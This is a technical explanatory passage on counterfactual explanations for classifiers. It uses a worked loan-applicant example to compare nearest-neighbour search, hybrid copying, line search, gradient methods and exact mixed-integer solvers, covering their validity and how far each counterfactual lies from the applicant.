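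They ran the same test on their own method, which searches the whole input space. Only 20.4% of its counterfactuals changed the person's age, and forbidding that change roughly doubled the distance for those people. The comparison isn't surprising, because a method that constructs its counterfactuals can leave age unchanged, whereas a search among real people has to find someone of the right age.

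*RealAC* (2025), which presents one such constructive method, handles these rules with a mask, a list of the features that may not change. After each update, the program copies the person's own values back into those features. A neighbour altered in this way is no longer guaranteed to be valid. Suppose the applicant can't reduce her debt score of 0.7. Nobody on file has that score, so a strict rule leaves no candidates. If the lender takes C and puts in the applicant's own debt score, the result is (0.6, 0.7), which the network refuses. Doing the same with B gives (0.75, 0.7), which it approves. Copying can therefore work, but each result must be run through the network, and every candidate may fail.

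#### Relaxing the rules

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) also return stored examples in *FACE*, but they further require that the network be confident about the candidate and that the candidate lie in a region with plenty of data. They argue that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the boundary, so someone who follows the advice might get the loan and then default. They also require a path from the query to the candidate that runs through other stored examples in small steps. A user can forbid particular steps, such as a change of sex.

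This adds another way to fail, because C may have members that no permitted path reaches. Poyiadzi and colleagues show this on artificial data with a small neural network and a minimum confidence of 0.75. When they linked each example to its two nearest neighbours and allowed steps of at most 0.25, the method found no counterfactual. With four neighbours and steps of up to 0.35, it found one they considered good. With ten neighbours and steps of up to 0.80, it found one they considered bad.

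They expect users to start with strict settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears. This seems sensible as long as the user knows which rule was dropped. If the software drops the rule about age without telling the user, it can return a valid counterfactual that requires the applicant to be younger.

### A valid point and a valid change

So far, validity has meant that the network approves a point, such as C. But people usually hear an explanation as a change, such as "reduce your debt score by 0.15". If the query is x and the counterfactual is x′, the change is δ = x′ − x. Applying δ to x gives x′, so as long as the lender's values for x are correct, the change is valid whenever x′ is.

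This no longer holds if part of x is a guess. Suppose the applicant's income score is missing, and the software fills in the average of the four people on file, about 0.69. Her record is now (0.69, 0.7), which the network refuses. The nearest candidate is again C, at (0.6, 0.55), so the recommended change is to lower her income score by 0.09 and her debt score by 0.15. But her real income score is 0.4, so this change would take her to (0.31, 0.55), and the network would refuse her again.

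The general rule is short. If x̂ is the record with the guess filled in, the recommended change is x′ − x̂, and applying it to the true x leads to

x + (x′ − x̂) = x′ + (x − x̂).

The applicant misses the counterfactual x′ by exactly the error in the guess, so the change works only if the network also classifies the point she reaches as approved.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) tested how often this goes wrong. Their main example is a power plant operator who wants to raise the output but has a faulty humidity sensor. They consider it ill-defined to ask how to change a loan decision if the lender can't reach one without the missing figure.

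They trained small neural networks on four datasets, covering wine quality, diabetes, concrete strength and power plant output, with 4 to 11 numerical features each. They took 100 test inputs from each dataset, deleted one, two or three values per input at random, and filled in the missing values in three ways. Then they ran ten methods for finding counterfactuals on the completed inputs. They checked whether the network assigned each counterfactual to the target class and whether the recommended change would have worked on the original input.

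Nine of the ten methods returned a valid point every time. The exception was the gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues, which can get stuck before it reaches the target class and returned a valid point 84.6% (± 14.3) of the time. The changes worked much less often. With one missing value, the median share that worked was 85.6% for robust methods and 71.3% for the others. With three missing values, the medians were 70.3% and 58.9%. Most of the robust methods aim for counterfactuals that stay valid when the network changes.

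The nearest-neighbour method in the test was KDTreeNNCE. *RobustX* (2025), the paper that presents the library, credits it to Brughmans and colleagues, although the code leaves out their requirement that prediction and label agree. Its points were valid in every case, as the proof says they must be. The table shows how often its changes worked with two missing values, next to those of RNCE, the robust version by Jiang and colleagues:

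| How the gaps were filled | Concrete: nearest neighbour | Concrete: RNCE | Power plant: nearest neighbour | Power plant: RNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training examples | 80% | 89% | 62% | 65% |
| By predicting each feature from the others | 68% | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| With the feature's average | 62% | 70% | 28% | 30% |

Each figure is based on 100 inputs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The method used to fill in missing values has a much larger effect. On the power plant data, the nearest-neighbour method's success rate is more than twice as high with the best way of filling them in as with the worst. That dataset has only four features, so two missing values are half of the input.

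The 28% may have another cause. Leofante and colleagues set the target as the class opposite to the true input's, but the completed input can already be in that class. The nearest candidate may then be very close to the completed input, and the recommended change will be too small to help.

The nearest neighbour did better than the closest possible counterfactual, which one of the other methods finds by mixed-integer programming, an exact form of optimisation. With gaps filled by prediction, that method's changes worked in 53% of cases on the concrete data, against 68% for the neighbour, and in 51% against 53% on the power plant data. The formula above suggests that this is because the closest possible counterfactual sits right at the boundary, so an error in the wrong direction pushes it back across, while a real example usually lies some distance from it.

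ARMIN, a method designed for missing values, did better still on the power plant data, where 75% of its changes succeeded. It searches for a counterfactual that works for several plausible ways of filling in the missing values. However, its counterfactuals were the least plausible in the study.

A lender can avoid most of this more simply by telling a loan applicant which values to reach instead of how much to change. She knows her own income, so "an income score of 0.6 and a debt score of 0.55" is correct even if the lender guessed her starting values wrong. The plant operator can't do the same for humidity, because the sensor that would show when the target is reached is broken.

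Even with complete information, people can't always change one feature without changing others. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that the nearest counterfactual therefore doesn't translate directly into a set of actions. The applicant might borrow to pay for a course that raises her income score to 0.6. If the loan raises her debt score to 0.75, the network will refuse her, although she has reached C's income. The survey argues that advisers should look for the least demanding actions that lead to approval, even if those actions don't take the person to the nearest counterfactual.

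## How much farther away is it than the closest possible counterfactual, and can it be moved closer?

For the refused applicant, at (0.4, 0.7), the search returned C at an L1 distance of 0.35. The closest possible counterfactual is at 0.30, so C is 0.05 farther away. The network approves anyone whose income score is at least as high as their debt score. Her income score is 0.3 lower, so her changes must add up to at least 0.3. Raising her income score to 0.7 would be enough, as would lowering her debt score to 0.4, or any mix of the two that closes the difference.

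The neighbour is itself a valid counterfactual, so its distance is an upper bound on the smallest possible distance. An exact solver can therefore ignore everything farther away than the neighbour.

A lower bound on the distance has to come from the network itself. If the score can rise by at most L per unit of distance, an applicant with score s has to move at least (0.5 − s)/L. For the lender's network, L is 0.25, the steepest slope of the logistic function, and the applicant's score is 0.4256, so she has to move at least 0.298. This bound is almost exact only because the network is so simple. For larger networks, the provable values of L are usually so high that the bound is close to zero.

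### When the gap is small

Call the closest possible counterfactual x\*, and draw a ball of radius ε around it, meaning all inputs within distance ε. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn example falls inside this ball and that the network assigns it to the target class. Then n independent examples all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the formula for an empty candidate set again, applied to a much smaller region.

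Otherwise, at least one valid example s lies in the ball. The triangle inequality says that a detour through x\* can't be shorter than the direct route from x to s, so

d(x, s) ≤ d(x, x\*) + d(x\*, s) ≤ d(x, x\*) + ε.

If a candidate s lies within ε of the closest possible counterfactual, then by the triangle inequality s is at most ε farther from the input than that counterfactual is. The search returns s or something closer, so the same bound holds for the neighbour it returns. L1, L2 and the mixed measure in NICE all satisfy the triangle inequality.

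Suppose the lender's past applicants are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, and take x\* = (0.55, 0.55) and ε = 0.05. In L1 distance the ball is a diamond with an area of 2ε² = 0.005. The network approves half of it, so p is 0.0025. With 1,000 applicants on file, the chance that none of them falls in the approved half is about 8%, and with 2,000 it is 0.7%.

In this case the argument is far too conservative. The point (0.55, 0.55) is only one of many at the minimum distance, and any approved applicant within 0.35 of the query would do as well. That region has an area of 0.0175, and the chance that none of 1,000 applicants falls in it is less than one in 40 million.

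#### What the argument assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the examples are independent of the ball. If the lender searches its training data, the same examples also shaped the network, and the network determines where x\* is. Training tends to put the boundary through the gaps between the two classes, where there are few examples to find. The simplest solution is to search examples the lender kept out of training. The formula then holds as stated for a new query.

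There is also a mathematical way around the problem, but it is expensive. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, uses a lemma that covers every ball at once, including balls that someone chooses after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball that holds at least a share 3α of the population contains at least a share α of the n examples, where

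α = (V ln 2n + ln(8/δ))/n

and V measures how flexible the family of balls is. For Euclidean balls, V is the number of features plus one. To apply this here, take a ball that lies wholly on the approved side and touches x\*. With ten features, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the ball has to hold about 3.5% of the population. For a ball fixed in advance, 0.05% would be enough for the same confidence.

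The examples must also be independent of each other. If the same people apply again and again, 5,000 records may be worth only 1,000.

p must also be greater than zero. If the closest possible counterfactual is a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job, the lender will find nobody nearby, however many records it collects.

### The number of features

The probability p shrinks very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose there are d features, each running from 0 to 1, with examples spread evenly. Cut the space into boxes with sides of length ε. There are about (1/ε)^d boxes, so n examples provide one per box on average when

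ε = n^(−1/d).

With 10,000 examples, this gives:

| Features | ε | Examples needed to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as many |
| 20 | 0.63 | about a million times as many |

With 20 features, an example in the same box as the closest possible counterfactual could still differ from it in every feature by 63% of that feature's range.

Neighbouring examples in real data can be closer together than the number of features suggests, because the features are related. Someone's income, tax bill and rent are three features, but if the tax and rent mostly follow from the income, the examples lie close to a curve instead of filling a cube. The distance between neighbours then depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a theoretical study of how models improve with more data, defines this dimension as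 the value d for which the distance shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the number of examples, n, grows. Kpotufe proves that predictions averaged over nearest neighbours improve at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension around the query, not on the number of features.

Estimates of d for tabular data are fairly low. *Less Noise, More Signal* (2025), a paper on optimisation in software engineering, reports a median of 5 for general datasets and 3.1 for software engineering datasets. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports 6 for a dataset of credit-card customers, with either of two encodings of the categories. With 10,000 examples and d = 6, ε is about 0.22.

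### Measured gaps

Jiang and colleagues report distances for small neural networks on four datasets. The table compares the average normalised L1 distance to the plain nearest neighbour with the distance to a counterfactual found by mixed-integer programming.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Nearest neighbour | Optimised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail) | 7 | 6,172 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 1.5 |
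| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 115,527 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| Adult (income) | 13 | 48,832 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 3.6 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21 | 9,871 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 3.8 |

The ratio rises with the number of features, as the formula would suggest, though four datasets are too few to prove much.

Karimi and colleagues found larger gaps on two of their three datasets. For a small neural network, the closest possible counterfactual was on average 93% closer than the nearest example on Adult and 96% closer on the credit-card data, but only 3% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has few features, so the dataset probably contains someone close to almost any combination of values.

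The credit-card result is surprising because the dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension is only 6, but a low intrinsic dimension helps only if the closest possible counterfactual lies where the data lie. If the examples lie near a curve, almost all points off the curve have no examples around them, and p there is zero for small ε. A solver that minimises distance alone can leave the curve, for instance by changing the income a little and leaving the tax bill as it was. As the lender collects more records, the neighbour's distance approaches that of the closest valid input *among those that occur in the population*, which can stay well above the minimum.

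Part of the gap on the credit-card data also comes from very small minimum distances. When Karimi and colleagues tightened the solver's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001, the average reduction rose from 85% to 96%, which would be very unlikely unless many of the minimum distances were tiny. Some of these customers were almost on the decision boundary, and a dataset of real people is unlikely to contain anyone that similar to them.

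#### More examples

*MCCE* (2021), which presents a counterfactual generator, also reports a test of how much extra data helps. The researchers searched random subsets of the training data for valid examples that shared the query's fixed features, such as age. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance fell from 0.90 with 1,000 examples to 0.61 with 50,000. Using 50 times as much data therefore reduced the distance by about a third, which is roughly what n^(−1/d) gives for d = 10. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures are for the whole distance and not just the gap.

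On Adult, the distance fell from 2.92 with 100 examples to 0.88 with the full training set, while coverage rose from 13% to 93%. (With only 100 people on file, there was usually no valid example of the right age.)

Adding real examples therefore closes the gap slowly. MCCE itself generates artificial examples instead. It fits a statistical model to the training data, draws 50,000 artificial people with the query's fixed features, and searches those whom the classifier assigns to the target class. When fitted to only 100 real examples from Adult, it had an average distance of 0.40 and a coverage of 100%.

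### Copying the neighbour's values

A cheaper repair starts from the neighbour and removes changes that the decision doesn't need. Brughmans and colleagues do this in NICE by building hybrids of the query and the neighbour:

1. Find the nearest neighbour and list the features in which it differs from the query.
2. For each feature on the list, make a copy of the current hybrid (at first, the query itself) and give it the neighbour's value for that feature.
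3. Keep the copy with the highest reward and take that feature off the list.
4. If the network assigns the result to a different class from the query, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

NICE requires the recorded outcome to match the prediction, so for the refused applicant it starts from B, at (0.75, 0.5), and not from C. There are two values to copy:

| Copied from B | Hybrid | Network's score | Gain in score | Distance | Gain per unit of distance |
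|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income score | (0.75, 0.7) | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.35 | 0.2484 |
| Debt score | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.475 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.2473 |

Copying the income score has the higher gain, and the network approves the result, so NICE stops. The distance falls from B's 0.55 to 0.35, and the applicant has to change only one feature instead of two. Starting from C would not have produced a closer counterfactual, because the network refuses both (0.6, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.55). The procedure would have ended with C itself, which is also at 0.35.

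#### The three rewards

NICE offers a choice of three rewards. Let s be the network's score for the target class, h the current hybrid and h′ the hybrid after one more copy. The rewards are

- sparsity: s(h′) − s(h)
- proximity: (s(h′) − s(h)) / (d(x, h′) − d(x, h))
- plausibility: (s(h′) − s(h)) × (e(h) − e(h′))

The first is the gain in score per feature changed, which is just the gain in score because every copy changes exactly one feature. The second is the gain in score per unit of distance. In tests by Brughmans and colleagues, the two often led to the same explanation, as they do for the applicant.

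In the third, e is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress examples and then restore them. It restores inputs more accurately when they resemble its training data, so a low error suggests that an input is plausible.

The plausibility reward multiplies the change in score by the change in plausibility. Either change can be negative, so a copy that lowers the score *and* makes the hybrid less plausible gets a positive reward. For example, changes of −0.1 in the score and −0.5 in plausibility give a reward of +0.05. This copy ranks above one that raises the score by 0.2 and lowers plausibility by only 0.1, which gets −0.02. Brughmans and colleagues point out that the second factor can be negative but report that the reward works in practice.

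#### Why it always ends with a valid point

The search will succeed even if the reward is badly chosen, though it may take longer. Suppose the neighbour differs from the query in k features. Each round copies one more of these features from the neighbour into the hybrid and never undoes an earlier copy. After k rounds the hybrid is identical to the neighbour, which the network assigns to the target class. The loop therefore stops within k rounds, and only at a point that has passed the test.

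With more than two classes, step 4 should test whether the hybrid is in the target class, not just whether its class has changed, because an intermediate hybrid could be in a third class. The proof still works because the last hybrid is in the target class.

If distance is the sum of the differences in each feature, the hybrid is never farther from the input than the neighbour is, because it differs from the input only in the features copied from the neighbour. NICE also starts with a valid answer, the neighbour itself, so a program that runs out of time can return that.

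But NICE doesn't always find the closest hybrid. If it had copied B's debt score first, the network would still have refused the applicant, and the only hybrid left would have been B, at a distance of 0.55. When ten features differ, there are 1,023 possible hybrids, and NICE tests at most 55 of them.

The proof depends on copying from a single valid example. Brughmans and colleagues describe a similar method called SEDC, which replaces the query's values with the average or most common value of each feature. Its last hybrid is therefore an average person, who may get the same decision from the network as the query. The lender's four past applicants have average scores of 0.69 for income and 0.46 for debt, and the network approves an applicant with those scores. SEDC would work for a refused applicant, but it could replace every feature of an approved one without reaching a refusal.

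*DisCERN* (2021) also copies from the neighbour, but chooses the features by relevance scores from another explanation method. Ranking the features once and copying them in that order takes at most k runs of the network, instead of NICE's k(k + 1)/2. However, the order may be worse, because it isn't updated after each copy.

### Moving along a line

Copying can only use values that the neighbour has. B's income score of 0.75 is more than the applicant needs, as 0.7 would have been enough. A line search can stop partway. It tests points on the straight line

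a · neighbour + (1 − a) · query,

starting from the neighbour at a = 1 and moving towards the query at a = 0. Jiang and colleagues use steps of 0.05 and replace the current answer only with points that pass the test, so it stays valid throughout.

From B, the point at a = 0.55 is (0.5925, 0.59). The network barely approves it, with a score of 0.5006, and its distance is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The next point, (0.575, 0.6), fails. From C, the same step size reduces the distance only to 0.315, even though C is the closer neighbour, because the last approved step happens to stop farther from the boundary.

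Bisection needs fewer runs of the network than testing the whole line in steps of 0.05, which takes 20. It keeps one refused point and one approved point, tests the point halfway between them, and replaces whichever of the two has the same decision as the midpoint. Between the applicant and B, it tests a = 0.5 (refused), 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 (all approved), 0.531 (refused) and 0.547 (approved). After these six runs, the closest approved point found is 0.3008 from the applicant.

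The program must return the approved end of the interval. The bisection routine printed in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) instead returns the last midpoint, which can be on either side of the boundary. The method then takes a small step across the boundary, and the counterfactual's validity depends on that step.

Bisection can also miss a closer answer. A complicated network may approve points only between a = 0.2 and 0.3 and above 0.7. Bisection would test 0.5, find a refusal, and converge to the crossing at 0.7. A line search that continues to the query would find the crossing at 0.2 if its steps are small enough.

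#### How close a line gets

Both methods get almost to the minimum of 0.30 in the lender's example, but this is a lucky case. Raising income by 0.1 helps exactly as much as lowering debt by 0.1 in this network, so every line towards someone with higher income and lower debt crosses the boundary at the same L1 distance.

Suppose another lender's network ignores debt and approves anyone with an income score of at least 0.6. The nearest approved example is at (0.65, 0.2). Moving from there in a straight line toward the applicant changes both features in proportion, so the search stops at about (0.6, 0.3), a distance of 0.6 from the applicant. Copying only the income score gives (0.65, 0.7), at a distance of 0.25, while the minimum possible is 0.2. Copying gets much closer here because the line search also reduces debt, which doesn't affect this network's decision.

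The two repairs work well together. In the original example, NICE gives (0.75, 0.7), and bisection from there lowers only the income score, to just above 0.7. The resulting counterfactual changes a single feature and is at practically the minimum distance from the applicant.

Another option is to try more lines. A baseline in *GLANCE* (2024), a paper on finding actions that help many people at once, samples points on the lines from the query to several neighbours and returns any valid ones. Sin and Toutounchian instead draw lines between random pairs of correctly classified examples, one from each class. They bisect each line to find a boundary point, store these points in a k-d tree, and look up the closest one for each query. The lender could do the bisecting once and use the stored points for every applicant until it retrains the network. Sin and Toutounchian report L2 distances 5% to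 50% lower than those of existing methods on four datasets.

Jiang and colleagues measured the separate effect of a line search, though in the version of their method that accepts only points that keep their class under small changes to the network's parameters. With their smaller allowance for such changes, the line search shortened the average distance by 4% to 14%. A line search without this requirement should have more room to shorten the distance, since it can go right up to the boundary.

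Categories are harder to handle on a line because no type of housing lies halfway between tenant and homeowner. Smyth and Keane give a similar example, advice to have 2.32 bedrooms. A program can round such values, but it must then run the network again on the rounded point. Sin and Toutounchian leave the categories unrounded and usually discard any boundary point whose categories don't match the query's. If no points are left, they change only the numerical features.

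### Reusing pairs of examples

Keane and Smyth wanted explanations that change at most two features, but found that real examples rarely provide them. In nearly all of the 20 datasets they checked, fewer than 1% of pairs from different classes differed in only one or two features. The share was low partly because they counted any numerical difference, however small. But they say it usually stays very low even when values within 1% of each other count as equal.

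Their method uses the few good pairs that exist. Each pair consists of an example x and an example x′ from another class that differ in only one or two features. To explain a new query, the program finds the pair whose x is most similar to the query, then copies the values from x′ into the query for only the features where x and x′ differ. If the network's decision doesn't change, the program tries the values of other examples from the class of x′, nearest first.

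Suppose the lender also has G on file, at (0.65, 0.6), whom the network approves. G and A, at (0.5, 0.6), differ only in income, so they form a pair. (The limit here is one difference, because there are only two features.) For the applicant at (0.4, 0.7), the program copies G's income score and gets (0.65, 0.7), which the network refuses. Copying C's income score of 0.6 also fails. Copying B's 0.75 succeeds and gives (0.75, 0.7), the same answer as NICE.

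For an applicant at (0.4, 0.95), the method returns nothing, because even copying the highest income score in the data, D's 0.9, is not enough. The plain search would have returned G, at a distance of 0.6. NICE can always keep copying features until it reaches a complete valid example, but this method has to stop after one or two, and the copied values are not guaranteed to be compatible with the rest of the query. The method also fails if the data contain no good pairs.

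Across five datasets, only about 11% of queries had a real example that differed from them in at most two features. Copying values from the most similar pair raised the share of queries with a counterfactual that close to about 40%, and trying other examples' values raised it to about 94%. In the wine dataset, the share rose from 6% to almost 90% with a library of only 559 pairs, drawn from 6,400 wines.

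These figures depend a lot on the setup. Smyth and Keane later tested the same method on ten datasets, with a smaller library of pairs and a strict test for the target class. Using many pairs instead of one nearly doubled coverage on average, and raised it above 80% on every dataset. The one-pair method must therefore have covered far less than 94% of queries in these tests. Using more pairs also produced closer counterfactuals, because the program had more candidates to choose from. But coverage is still too low for a lender that has to explain every refusal.

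### No longer a real applicant

The repaired points for the refused applicant differ in how much of them is real:

| Counterfactual | Income score | Debt score | L1 distance | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | one past applicant |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 | one past applicant |
| Copying from B | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.35 | B's income, the applicant's own debt |
| Line search from B | 0.5925 | 0.59 | 0.3025 | neither |

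Copying a neighbour's values keeps each value realistic, since somebody had it, but the combination may be new. With more features, the combination may also make no sense, for example if the program copies a neighbour's 20 years in the job but leaves the applicant's age at 25. A line search can produce individual values that nobody has had.

The network approves all four points, so they are equally valid. But B represents a person who borrowed and repaid, while the lender has no record of anyone with an income score of 0.75 and a debt score of 0.7.

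## How do optimisation-based methods search, and which of them guarantee validity?

Optimisation-based methods search the whole input space instead of a file of past applicants. Gradient methods move a trial point step by step to improve the value of an objective function. They work on very large networks but don't guarantee validity, because the point where they stop may still be classified as a refusal. Exact methods rewrite the network as constraints and pass them to a solver, which can prove both that its answer is valid and that no valid point is closer. The proof can get much harder as networks grow, and the tests described below all use small ones.

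### Following the slope

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the network's score, y is the score the user asks for, and λ is a weight. The first term shrinks as the score approaches y, and the second grows as x′ moves away from the query. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the input. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the network seemed to work equally well.

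The simplest such algorithm is gradient descent. At each step, it computes the slope of the formula with respect to each feature, multiplies each slope by a small step size, and changes that feature of x′ by the resulting amount in the direction that lowers the formula's value.

Suppose the search starts from the refused applicant's own values, (0.4, 0.7), with L1 distance, y = 1, λ = 10 and a step size of 0.05. Raising her income score lowers the first term at a rate of 2.81 and raises the distance at a rate of 1. The net rate is 1.81, so the first step raises the income score by 0.05 × 1.81 = 0.09. The debt score falls by the same amount. At the new point, (0.49, 0.61), the network's score is 0.47, up from 0.43. A second step leads to (0.57, 0.53), which the network approves with a score of 0.51, at a distance of 0.34 from her original values.

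That would be a good place to stop, but the formula's total keeps falling until the score reaches 0.74, at a distance of 1.35. The closest possible counterfactual is at a distance of 0.30.

The table shows where the formula is lowest for other settings:

| Score asked for (y) | Weight (λ) | Final score | Decision | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.426 | refuse | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.480 | refuse | 0.22 |
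| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.498 | refuse | 0.29 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.426 | refuse | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.740 | approve | 1.35 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.927 | approve | 2.83 |

If the lender sets a target score of exactly 0.5, no weight λ is large enough for the search to reach it. The squared gap is almost flat near zero, so just before the score reaches the target, raising it further adds more to the distance term than it takes off the weighted squared gap. The final score falls short by about 2/λ. If the target is 1, the search either stays at the query or moves much too far from it. A target of 0.51 with a weight of 1,000 works well here, giving a final score of 0.508 at a distance of 0.33.

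Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to y. But a score close to the threshold can still be on the wrong side of it. In one example, they asked what would give a patient a diabetes risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they report score 0.51. If the threshold is 0.5, a counterfactual with that score is valid only for a patient who started below it.

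### Getting stuck

Even with well-chosen settings, the search can stop at a local minimum, a point where every small move makes the formula worse although a better point exists farther away. Networks built from max(0, z) produce these easily. Suppose another lender's network computes

σ(4 · max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − 0.2).

The classifier ignores debt and approves anyone with an income score of at least 0.55. The applicant's income score is 0.4, so she needs only another 0.15. But the max term is zero when the income score is below 0.5, so a slight increase leaves the classifier's output at 0.45. Any small move increases the distance without changing the output, so a search that starts from her values never leaves them. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a slope of zero.

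The nearest-neighbour search has no trouble with this network. It uses no slopes, and it returns C, whose income score is 0.6.

The usual remedy is to run the search from several starting points and keep the best result, as Wachter and colleagues did with random starting values. In this example, a start with an income score above 0.5 would succeed, but with many features there is no guarantee that any start will.

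Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, treat this as a key problem of gradient methods. When their search settles, the program checks whether the total is below a limit set by the user. If it isn't, the program adds random noise and searches again, up to a maximum number of attempts. It adds noise only to features that already differ from the query, to avoid changing more of them. If the search has settled back on the query itself, as it could in the example above, no features differ and so no noise is added. The limit also applies to a weighted sum in which validity is only one term.

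Yes/no features cause a different kind of failure, because the search can give them impossible values. In Wachter and colleagues' grade-predicting network, race was either 0 or 1, but their search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then taking the result closer to the original input. The number of runs doubles with each such feature, so ten features would need 1,024 runs.

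### Several answers at once, and a pull towards real data

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, a widely used method that looks for several counterfactuals at once. The idea is that an applicant who can't follow one suggestion may be able to follow another. DiCE minimises the average score penalty plus a multiple of the average distance, minus a multiple of a diversity term. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, the diversity term is

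1 − (1/(1 + D))².

This is zero if the two are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The applicant could raise her income score to 0.7 or lower her debt score to 0.4. These two counterfactuals are 0.6 apart in L1 distance, so their diversity is 0.61. (For more than two, DiCE uses the determinant of a table of such closeness values.)

Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared gap, because it rewards going far past the threshold. They used the penalty max(0, 1 − z), where z is the network's output before the logistic function. This penalty is zero once z reaches 1, so going further doesn't reduce it. For the lender's network, though, z = 1 means a score of 0.73, which is still well past the boundary.

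DiCE starts from random points and takes at most 5,000 steps. Mothilal and colleagues say that it may not always reach the desired class, because its objective can have many local minima. In their tests on four datasets, nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, but they were farther from the query than those of methods that ignore diversity.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, add a term that pulls the search towards a typical member of another class. One version builds a k-d tree of stored examples for each class, grouping them by the class the model assigns rather than the recorded label. It then finds the k-th nearest example in each tree and uses the closest of these as its target. With k = 1 and two classes, this target is the nearest-neighbour counterfactual.

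The pull can replace the score term, which saves a lot of computation when the program has access only to the model's outputs. With the score term, the program has to estimate each slope by changing one feature at a time, which takes 1,568 runs of the model per step for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. The pull alone needs one run per step, to check whether the class has changed.

A search that is drawn towards a valid neighbour can still stop at an invalid point. Suppose it minimises only the squared Euclidean distance to the query plus θ times the squared distance to the neighbour. The minimum lies on the straight line between them, a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of the way to the neighbour. On the line to C, the output of the original lender's network changes to approval 6/7 of the way along, so θ must be at least 6. With θ = 1, the search stops halfway, at (0.5, 0.625), and the applicant would be refused.

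### What a final check can and can't do

Running the network on the final answer shows whether it is a valid counterfactual. If it isn't, the program can search again from another starting point, but that may also fail to find a valid one.

A gradient search program can remember the closest valid point it has passed through, such as (0.57, 0.53) in the worked example, and return that instead of the last one. It can also run the nearest-neighbour search first and keep the result as a fallback. This combined method has the same guarantee as the nearest-neighbour search, and it returns a closer valid point whenever the gradient search finds one. On tabular data, finding the neighbour usually takes so little computing time that there is little reason to omit the fallback.

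### Writing a network as constraints

Exact methods search without gradients, for example by using a mixed-integer programming solver. These solvers accept linear equations and inequalities, and variables that must be whole numbers. In a typical small network, only the ReLU function, max(0, z), doesn't already fit this form.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use an encoding from earlier work on checking neural networks. Suppose z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let a be the ReLU's output and b a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Then four constraints are enough:

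- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u · b
- a ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

If b = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, it forces a = z, and since a can't be negative, this is possible only if z is at least 0. If b = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and the second allows this only if z is at most 0. In both cases, a = max(0, z).

For example, let l = −3 and u = 5. If z = 2, then b = 0 would require a to be at least 2 and at most 0, so b must be 1, which gives a = 2. If z = −1, then b = 1 would require a to be at least 0 and at most −1, so b must be 0, which gives a = 0.

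The whole problem for the refused applicant is then to minimise t₁ + t₂ subject to

- t₁ ≥ x₁′ − 0.4 and t₁ ≥ 0.4 − x₁′
- t₂ ≥ x₂′ − 0.7 and t₂ ≥ 0.7 − x₂′
- a₁ = max(0, x₁′) and a₂ = max(0, x₂′), each written as above
- a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.

The first two lines make t₁ and t₂ the absolute changes in income and debt. The last line requires the network to approve. The constraints can omit the nonlinear logistic function because σ(z) ≥ 0.5 exactly when z ≥ 0. A deeper network needs one linear equation for each unit's input and four constraints for each ReLU.

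Rules are also easy to add. Requiring that the applicant's age not fall takes one more inequality. If she must have exactly one type of housing, the program gives each type a variable that is 0 or 1 and requires the variables to add up to 1. The same kind of constraint prevents fractional categories, such as a race of 0.3.

#### What the solver proves

Once every b has a value, only linear constraints remain, and a solver can handle these quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations of b values, which can be up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) for a network with 24 ReLUs.

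Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of values for the b variables. The solver first lets these variables take fractions between 0 and 1. The smallest distance in this easier problem can't be larger than the true smallest distance, so it is a lower bound. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with a variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, computes a new bound for each, and continues to split. Whenever the bound for a group of combinations is at least as large as the distance of a valid point the solver already has, it discards the group.

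When no groups are left, the solver has a valid point and a proof that no other valid point is closer, up to a small tolerance. If there is no valid point, it proves that none exists. For the refused applicant, it returns a point at a distance of 0.30.

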